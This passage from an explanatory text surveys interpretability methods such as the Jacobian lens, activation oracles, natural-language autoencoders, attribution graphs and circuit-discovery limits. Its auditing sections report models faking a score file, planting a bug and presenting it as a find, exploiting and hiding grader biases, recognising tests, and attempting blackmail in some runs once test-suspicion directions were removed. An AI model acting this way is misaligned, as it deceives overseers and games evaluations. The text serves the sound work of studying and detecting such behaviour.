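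Gurnee and colleagues tried this mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked it to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens's list, and when they swapped it for "Rugby", the model named rugby. Across fourteen such categories, the swapped-in word reached the model's top five answers in 88 per cent of trials. This is a fairly easy test, because the lens picks directions by their tendency to produce particular words, so the rugby direction could be expected to produce "rugby".

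The spider question is stronger evidence, because neither "spider" nor "ant" appears in the model's output. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated step, swapping that step made the matching new answer the top-ranked one in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the numbers themselves began to work about 17 per cent of the network's depth later than swapping the animals, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs. If the animal swap worked only because the spider direction contained a little of the direction for "8", both swaps should have begun to work at the same depth.

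Swapping concepts can also change what a model plans to write. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Swapping "light" in for "fight" made the line end in "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed from "coming" to "morning" to suit "light", which the model had not yet written.

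One swap can also change the answers to several questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes four questions about France's capital, language, continent and currency. The same swap from France to China changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the model had a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one swap could not have changed all four answers.

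The wider results were more mixed. Gurnee and colleagues ran 192 swaps across countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 76 of them the model ranked the correct new answer first. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures occurred where the original concept had barely shown up in the lens, so a designer can check the reading first to get a fair idea of whether a swap will work.

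### Two routes for the same fact

The clearest evidence of how broadly a swap affects a model came from a Spanish passage that never named its language. The researchers replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" while the model read each of several questions about the passage.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
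| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway (it does) | Yes | Yes |

Seven other passages gave much the same pattern. "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates for every kind of task, including those the swap didn't affect. For those tasks, as in the second kettle network, the reading was accurate, but the output didn't depend on what it showed. Unlike that network, the model does use the language of the passage when it continues the text, but it gets that information from somewhere the lens doesn't reach.

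Sometimes a concept appears in the lens only when a question requires it. Models track how many characters a line contains to break lines at a consistent width. While Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of consistent width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

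Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning, which passes through a shared store that the lens can read, and practised routines, which don't. They compare the store to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose as the basis of conscious access in people, though they take no position on whether models have experiences. A swap can therefore change a model's answers about a fact without changing routines that depend on the same fact. The Spanish swap partly passes the third of the five tests, which is whether an edit carries over to related cases.

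### Removing what the lens can see

This store holds little at a time. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 lens directions are active above chance, and together they account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. There are fewer separate ideas than active directions. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were present in the lens at once.

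To find out what depends on this small share, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already likely to say next, so that a failure would reflect lost reasoning and not just a missing word. They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks.

Even under the heaviest removal, the model scored close to normal on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment, judging grammar and extracting answers from a passage. Its accuracy fell nearly to zero on questions that required an unstated intermediate step. Its performance on translation, summarising, analogies, ciphers and sonnets fell below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics dropped much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the intermediate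 results were then written down.

Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the store, yet TriviaQA, a test of short factual questions, was among the tasks on which performance fell. Gurnee and colleagues accept that they cannot predict whether a given task will need the contents of the lens.

Another experiment tested whether the lens directions matter more than other directions that carry the same concept. The researchers averaged activations over varied prompts that all implied the same unspoken step, such as China, to get a direction for that step without using the lens. They then split this direction into a part that lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the model's answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent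 of trials, and in just 6 per cent when they also held the lens part at its original value. So most of what a probe picks up about a concept may have little to do with how the model reasons with it.

### Signs of faked data, a planted goal and a recognised test

This makes the lens attractive for auditing, where a model's written answer may leave out something important. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, auditors asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The lens showed "realistic" over the sentence in which the model decided on the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. In another case, the model failed to find a bug, planted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course, and "fake" before it had written anything about deception.

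The lens also showed signs of a planted goal. Researchers had trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the program that graded its answers, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. At the start of the model's replies, "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words, even when the question was 17 times 23. They never appeared there in a version of the model without the planted goal, and the logit lens found neither word.

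The most disputed case involves a well-known test in which a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is also having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and related words and ran the test again. The model then wrote that the scenario was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. In most runs it still declined on ethical grounds, so suspicion of a test only partly explained its good behaviour.

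Nanda is cautious about this result because removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and a model that never writes down its suspicion may reason differently afterward. Banning the same words from its output might have had a similar effect. He still expects that some of the change is real.

The blackmail transcript also shows how easily someone could misread the lens. Just before the model's turn, the lens's list included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder", but the unaltered model then refused every time. The words may reflect an option the model considered, or just the subject of the emails it had read. An alarm triggered by such words would have gone off even though the model behaved well.

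### What the lens misses

The lens can show only concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", and a concept with no convenient word may not show up at all. The list also doesn't show how concepts relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all be present without any indication of what has eight of what. In roughly the first third of the layers the readings are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the store is empty there or the averaged matrix is too crude to read it. No one has been able to make sense of some later readings either.

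These results come from the company that built the models and the lens, so outside replication matters. Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from just 25 prompts. They reproduced the general pattern, including weak but positive effects from swapping words that the model was about to report, and good results on tasks that mixed languages. Their tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks could be because the model is weaker or because they made mistakes.

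On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the step had some effect on Qwen, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. This fits an alternative account that Nanda raises. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general "Frenchness" with a "capital city" direction and produce Paris without first identifying France. Swapping France for another country would then work because it changed the Frenchness. The timing evidence from the Claude models counts against this account, but the question remains open for Qwen. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to need two steps.

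Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases as single tokens. Some of them, with meanings such as "what does it mean", unexpectedly appeared in the lens when the model processed puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Subtracting the directions for these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun. The finding is preliminary, but it suggests that a lens for an English-language model may miss similar concepts because English needs several words to express them.

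Overall, Nanda finds the evidence for a store of intermediate results convincing and wants to use the lens on Google's Gemini models. He expects it to be most useful for suggesting explanations when a model has done something strange, and less useful for confirming them. He also expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms. Its errors should matter more for editing than for reading, because removing an imperfect direction leaves part of the concept behind, and strengthening the edit to compensate also amplifies whatever else the direction contains. Building the lens takes little compute. A lens built from ten prompts is nearly as good as one built from a thousand, and his group built a version for a 397-billion-parameter model in about an hour on eight graphics processors.

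### Asking another model to describe an activation

Sentences can express relations that a list of words cannot. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The oracle is a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

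h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle then trains on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about hidden instructions given to the original model, such as an order to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle has to reproduce up to 20 tokens from just before or after the activations, which works with any text because it needs no labels. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took ten hours on one graphics processor.

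The harder tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one set, each model hinted at a secret word but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On a test with hidden instructions in code, the margin was smaller, at 59 per cent to 52.

An oracle may also answer correctly without detecting anything about the model's own processing. An activation at the end of a passage contains much of the information in that passage, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct the text from the activation and answer from that. The secret-word test avoids this problem because the word was not in the text, but many simpler tests do not. To improve oracles, the paper proposes better conversational data, activations from several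 layers and positions at once, and a stronger injected signal, but it expects bigger gains from a better unlabelled training task.

The question itself can mislead an oracle. If an auditor asks whether a model believes its user is Russian, the question already contains a plausible answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles with a simpler recipe and found that rewording a question could raise or lower scores by 10 per cent. In one case, the model under study had received a request about bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle confidently attributed the model's answer to the memorability of a brand name.

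### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

Natural-language autoencoders, the method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose, work without a question. Like a sparse autoencoder, the system compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few paragraphs of ordinary text. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a description z. Another, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation R(z). Training lowers the average squared error:

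L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with lower reconstruction error more likely. The pair produced nonsense when trained from scratch, so the researchers first trained both on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this training, the reconstructions accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in activations, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to between 60 and 80 per cent.

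This objective doesn't reward true descriptions, so the two halves could in principle develop a private code in which ordinary-looking sentences give the reconstructor information different from their plain meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning.

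A more immediate problem is that the descriptions often make false claims about the input text, and they did so at a roughly constant rate throughout training. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Naming a related chronicle probably gets the reconstructor close to the right activation, which would explain the error. General themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. But these checks cover only claims about the text, so they can't show whether a claim about the model's suspicions is correct.

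For such claims, the researchers checked whether the descriptions changed when they should. They searched the descriptions for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. They found these signs in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. More realistic prompts generally lowered the rate. On the blackmail test, however, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than the model's writing did, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply. The measure is therefore better for comparing two conditions than for estimating how often a model suspects a test.

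Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, a designer can also edit a model by editing a sentence. Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The rhyme changed about half the time, sometimes producing clumsy lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". In another test, the user asked for an odd number but a hidden instruction rewarded even numbers, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. The edit involved no particular answer, so it probably changed how the model represented the rule.

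By Nanda's reading of the automated audits, the Jacobian lens did about as well as these autoencoders in some settings but much worse at detecting replies in the wrong language. The autoencoders' full-sentence descriptions had an obvious advantage there. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker well before any Russian appeared. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

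A description can suggest where to look without establishing what happened. In one audit, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the number, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. To check the rest of the account, they had to trace which earlier activations had produced the final "491". They found that the model had used both numbers but had relied more on its own.

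## Tracing how concepts combine into a computation

A designer needs to know which concepts affect which, as well as which are active. Suppose a tool lists "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "Austin" as active while a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The list fits equally well whether the model works out the state and then retrieves its capital, or has memorised "Austin" as the answer to questions about Dallas and activates "Texas" without that affecting the answer.

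Swapping concepts with the Jacobian lens gives some of this information, but someone first has to guess which concept to swap. An attribution graph starts from the model's answer and works backwards, showing which units contributed to it and which earlier units activated those units.

### Building an attribution graph

The toy model of the kettle sentence is small enough that we can draw the graph by hand. Its one neuron had a sum of 1, which divides exactly between the two things already in the residual stream. The model's preference for "hot" over "cold", which was 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, also divides exactly between them.

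| Source | Effect on the neuron | Direct effect on "hot" minus "cold" |
|---|---|---|
| The word "is" | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| "Kettle" and "boiled", through attention | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| The neuron | | 0.5 |

The direct effects of the words cancel out, so the whole preference comes from the neuron, which gets most of its activation from "kettle" and "boiled". The graph therefore has one main path, from those two words through the neuron to "hot".

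A real model has too many units for this, and its neurons can be hard to label. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems in five steps.

They begin by replacing the neurons with units that are easier to read. A sparse autoencoder would rewrite activations that already exist, but they need something that does a layer's work, so they train a transcoder, which takes a layer's input and predicts its output. In their cross-layer version, each unit reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. If x(l) is the stream at layer l, the units' activations a(l) and the predicted output ŷ(l) are:

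a(l) = g(E(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l)

Here g sets weak activations to zero, and E and D are grids of weights. Training adjusts the weights to bring ŷ(l) close to the real output while keeping few units active. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the largest transcoder had 30 million units, of which about 235 were active for each token.

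The best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as extra "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also reuse the original run's attention pattern, which sets how much each position takes from every other. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

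Next they compute how much each unit directly affects each later one. With attention fixed, this takes only a multiplication:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the earlier unit, and w(s→t) is the sum of all direct connections from it to the later unit. The effects arriving at a unit add up to its input, as 0.3 and 0.7 did in the toy example.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the third step is pruning. The researchers take the absolute values of the effects arriving at each node, rescale them to add up to 1, and put them in a matrix A. A² gives the strength of the two-step paths between nodes, A³ gives the strength of the three-step paths, and the sum A + A² + A³ + … measures how much each node influences the output through paths of any length. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses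 about a fifth of the behaviour it explained.

Then someone groups the remaining units by hand. A graph may contain three units for the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. If all that matters in this prompt is that the word starts with D, the three units go in one group. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The last step is to test it by changing a group's activation in the original model and checking whether later groups and the output respond as the graph predicts.

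### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and "Texas" then combined with "capital" to promote "Austin". It also had a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used both the two-step route and a shortcut.

When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" units, the "Texas" units weakened but the units for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" units left the "Texas" units mostly intact. To test the middle step, the researchers took the "California" units from a matching question about Oakland and activated them in place of the "Texas" units. The model then output "Sacramento". Swapping in units for places that were not US states also worked, but some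 of these swaps had to be stronger, which may mean that the circuit works more readily for states than for other places.

Arora and colleagues repeated this case study in their Dallas experiment on Llama's neurons and got similar results. They didn't need a second network, so they had no error nodes, but they too held the attention patterns fixed.

A graph can also reveal a procedure that few people would have guessed. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used parallel paths. One combined the final digits, through a unit for a 6 plus a 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. Another estimated that the sum was around 92. Together they gave 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the units for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, which kept the tens digit from the size estimate but had the wrong last digit. When they suppressed the units for a number ending in 9 instead,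 the model answered 91. This suggests that the model wasn't simply adding the remaining digit to itself, which would have given 98 in the first case but 92 in the second.

According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, researchers from five organisations have since worked together to replicate and extend the method. The software library *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, lets people draw and test these graphs on open models that already have transcoders.

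### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Holding the attention patterns fixed causes some of the failures. The toy's graph doesn't show why the attention layer took information from "kettle". Ameisen and colleagues give a more serious example, a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because a unit for text following "(B)" was active. It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that happened in the computation of where to attend.

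Error nodes can hide just as much. When a user asked for a program to steal passwords and scrambled the letters to disguise the request, Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Transcoders do worst on unusual text, which people tend to write when trying to get around a model's safeguards.

The graphs also show only active units, although an inactive unit can matter too. Haiku has units that represent being unable to answer. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. Someone explaining why the model invented an answer would have to notice that they were off. Lindsey and colleagues found these units by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

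Sometimes the transcoder gets the right output through a different computation from the model's. A single unit can write to many layers at once, so the transcoder can skip steps. Given the puzzle "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", a transcoder limited to single layers showed a chain of seven Copenhagen units, which the cross-layer version reduced to units in the first layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, demonstrates in a small logical network with known workings that these transcoders can rewrite a multi-step procedure as a sum of one-step shortcuts, and that the usual penalty on active units encourages this. The error makes a model's reasoning appear to take fewer steps than it does. It would be more likely to hide the Texas step than to invent it, and the Sacramento test was in any case done on the original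 model.

Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graphs' predicted influence of one unit on another and the actual effect of removing the first unit. When they made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged more with each further layer. A graph is therefore a good way for a designer to choose which units to try changing, but it poorly predicts the exact result of a change near the start of the model.

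### Separating an item from its role

Both attribution graphs and concept lists have trouble showing how concepts are arranged. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three concepts. If a model represented a sentence by adding up a direction for each word, the two sentences would produce identical activations.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a solution that Smolensky, one of the co-authors, had proposed in 1990. It gives each item a list of numbers f and each role, such as subject or object, a list r. Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other, written f ⊗ r, gives a grid for that item in that role, and adding the grids gives the whole structure:

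activation ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Let cats be (2, 1), dogs (1, 3), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" gives a grid with (2, 1) in the first row and (1, 3) in the second, and "dogs chase cats" gives the same rows in the opposite order. In a real network the role vectors are not this simple, and W and b stretch and shift the grid, so no single number looks like a subject or an object.

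McCoy and colleagues' method, DISCOVER, learns the values of f, r, W and b that best match a network's activations. The researcher must specify the items and roles in advance. In the main test, McCoy and colleagues replaced the network's activations for the varying part of the input with the formula's output, at every layer, and let the network continue from there. GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, did almost as well with the replaced activations as with its own on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. The largest drop in average accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

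Because the formula is a sum, the researchers could edit one part by subtracting its grid and adding another. Given −2 + 3 × −4, they replaced the grid for "3 in this role" with the one for "8 in this role", which should change GPT-OSS's answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time. They could also keep an item and change its role. Moving "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists" made the model respond as it would to "The polite economists stopped the tourists", and edits like this worked 98 per cent of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the expected answer in 90.3 per cent of cases on average.

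Typing 8 instead of 3 would also produce −34. The experiment matters because the researchers calculated each edit from a formula, without copying activations from another prompt, and the model's later layers processed the result as a normal input. This is good evidence that the model keeps items and roles separable. The edits also showed where the model keeps this information. Changing an item worked almost as well when the researchers altered only the activations at that word, but changing a role worked much less well unless they also altered the activations at later words. A designer who wants to change how a model has combined the parts of a sentence would therefore have to make many coordinated edits.

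DISCOVER describes how a model stores a sum or a sentence, but McCoy and colleagues make no claim about how the model builds that representation or calculates with it. All six tasks also have a grammar that a researcher can write down beforehand. Listing the roles in a negotiation or a plan to deceive someone would be much harder.

### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

An attribution graph covers only one prompt. Reading the connections between transcoder units directly from the weights would be more useful, because the weights are the same for every prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues found that these connections are full of interference. Two units can have a strong connection that never affects anything because they are never active together.

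Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. It tries to write them as a sum of simpler pieces, each of which carries out one mechanism. A grid of four weights is enough to show the idea:

(2, 1; 1, 2) = (1.5, 1.5; 1.5, 1.5) + (0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5)

The semicolon separates the two rows. For the input (1, 1), the first piece gives (3, 3) and the second gives zero. For (1, −1), the first gives zero and the second gives (1, −1). If the network only receives these two inputs, it has two separate mechanisms, even though all four weights belong to both. Deleting individual weights can't isolate either mechanism, but subtracting one piece removes the corresponding mechanism and leaves the other intact.

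In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for such pieces. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and any one input should need as few of them as possible. The method recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks, including one that stored more features than it had dimensions and one that spread its computation over two layers. It took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings.

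*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more stable way to split a network's parameters into pieces. The method estimates how much each piece matters for an input, shrinks the unimportant pieces by random amounts, and requires the output to stay the same. Training therefore includes a test, by intervention, of whether those pieces are unimportant. The experiments still used toy networks, though somewhat larger ones than earlier work. Christensen and Riggs (2025) extended the approach to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They recovered a known two-step circuit in a toy model, and in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, they found pieces connected with concepts such as golf and basketball.

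If the approach works on larger models, it would suit editing well, since each piece is already a set of changes to the weights. Researchers can also apply it to the weights that determine attention, which attribution graphs treat as fixed. But finding a golf component in GPT-2 falls far short of decomposing a model like Haiku.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

All of these methods are used to find the procedure behind a behaviour, which assumes there is only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logic offers several ways to do this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check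 for "first but not second" or "second but not first".

The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could do the task with everything else removed, and found 85. They then assigned each neuron in these circuits a logical operation consistent with its activations. There were about 536 valid assignments per circuit.

Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They used causal abstraction, which requires the algorithm and the network to respond in the same way to matching interventions. In the Oakland test, for example, if the algorithm has a step called "state", replacing its value with "California" should change the algorithm's answer to "Sacramento", and replacing the matching activations should do the same to the model's answer. The team tested two algorithms for exclusive or and found 159 ways to match them to the network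 with perfect scores, including at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Language models must fit a huge number of tasks into their weights, which gives some reason to hope that they allow fewer rival interpretations, but nobody has established this.

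Part of the problem is that the test is weak, because a circuit that can do the job alone may not be the one the network relies on. Arora and colleagues used the reverse test, removing the circuit and checking that the behaviour disappears, which would rule out some of the 85 circuits. If two circuits share no units and each is sufficient, removing one leaves the other working, so both fail this test. A network may also use several routes at once. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt, and in such cases several circuits can each describe part of the computation. Neither point helps when two explanations assign contradictory operations to the same neurons.

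Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic answer, that an explanation only has to support prediction and control. This seems right for many edits. If two accounts of how a network computes exclusive or both correctly predict the effect of every intervention a designer plans to make, the designer can use either. But the accounts may disagree about a change that nobody has tested, and then it matters which one is true.

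In a real language model, the choice of method adds to the disagreement. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would report compatible findings about the same model, as a regulator might expect. The model, GPT-2 small, had to complete sentences such as "After Ana and Luis sat down, Luis passed the salt to". Mahale varied seven choices an analyst must make, such as how to switch off the rest of the network and how to score the result, using only options from published tools. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale reduced each circuit to a simple statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

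The statements differed in 73.2 per cent of pairs. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, and circuits of such different sizes would naturally differ. The scoring methods also measure different things, such as whether a circuit is enough by itself or whether the model fails without it. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and only the layers they lay in, the disagreement fell to 27.1 per cent, compared with 38.2 per cent for random circuits. So the circuits contain information, but two careful analysts could still direct a designer to layers at opposite ends of the model.

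### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to causal abstraction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To match an algorithm to a network, a researcher needs a map that translates activations into the algorithm's steps. Most researchers use linear maps, like the dot product used to read "heat" in the toy model, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, sufficiently flexible maps can match any network to any algorithm.

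Suppose a layer's activations record the numbers 7 and 8, but the network never multiplies them. A flexible enough map can multiply them itself, making it look as if the layer contains 56. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this problem using language models whose weights were still random. These models couldn't do the name-completion task at all, yet with a flexible map they passed every test of whether they were running an algorithm for it.

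Allowing only simple maps rules out the trick with 56, because the network itself must then perform the computation, but it assumes that networks store the information they use in a simple form. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, lie on loops, and a rule that allows only single directions could miss them. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility is acceptable.

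Testing a map on cases it has not seen offers some protection. DISCOVER's formula is rigid enough to fail. When McCoy and colleagues applied it to networks that reversed lists, counting positions from the left gave a poor match, while counting from both ends gave a nearly perfect one. They also hid some combinations from DISCOVER during training, such as the letter C in third place. If a network stored each combination as a separate, unrelated item, DISCOVER would have to guess where to put the hidden ones, and with three of them in a list it would be right at most one time in six. In most of the letter networks it did far better than guessing, which it could not have done by merely memorising the training cases.

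Another approach is to state the assumptions and prove what follows from them. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) treat concepts as hidden causes of a network's activations and ask when the activations determine the concepts. In one of their examples, a network has two possible activations, u and v, which are equally common. There might be two equally common concepts, one that always produces u and one that always produces v. Or one concept might be present three-quarters of the time and produce u in two-thirds of those cases and v in the others, while a second concept, present the rest of the time, always produces v. Both accounts predict the same activations, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Assuming that a concept always produces the same activation rules out the second account. Squires and Ravikumar give general conditions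 under which this kind of assumption leaves a unique answer, apart from trivial changes such as relabelling, but someone still has to show that a real network meets those conditions.

### The cost of searching

Even if researchers agree on what counts as the right circuit, finding it may take too long. The neurons of Llama 3.1 8B alone can form 2 to the power of 458,752 different sets. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that for many natural versions of the problem, such as finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, no method is fast on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Many versions remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this difficulty may permanently prevent researchers from narrowing the possible mechanistic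 explanations down to one.

These worst-case results show that there are networks on which every fast method would fail, but training may rarely produce such networks. Researchers also seldom need the smallest circuit. Arora and colleagues' quick scoring method found a circuit of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement. A circuit of 150 might exist, but a designer would lose little by using the larger one. The larger worry is that a quick method isn't guaranteed to find a circuit that exists, so failing to find one for deception, for example, would not show that the model has none.

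Adolfi and colleagues also identify easier problems whose solutions are still useful. One is to find a circuit that produces the behaviour and contains at least one unit it needs. A designer can start with the whole network, which performs the behaviour, and remove units one at a time until the behaviour stops. The last unit removed was essential to the circuit that remained just before its removal. The procedure needs at most one test per unit, and it gives a designer who wants to disable the behaviour a first unit to try. The full network may have a backup for that unit, though, so the designer would still have to remove only that unit from the intact network and check that the behaviour stops.

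## Steering behaviour by adding concept directions

A designer may be able to make a model sound more cheerful by finding one direction that tracks cheerfulness and adding some of it to the model's activations while it writes, without finding the circuit behind the trait. Swaps with the Jacobian lens do something similar for single words. Most steering uses directions that researchers build from examples, so it can also handle concepts that no single word expresses, such as being afraid of marriage.

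### Building a direction and adding it

Researchers start with two sets of prompts that differ mainly in whether they invoke the concept. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) asked a model for its thoughts on 400 general statements, such as "Money can't buy happiness". In half of the prompts, they first told the model to play someone who is afraid of marriage. They then recorded each layer's activations near the end of every prompt.

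The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract one average from the other:

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

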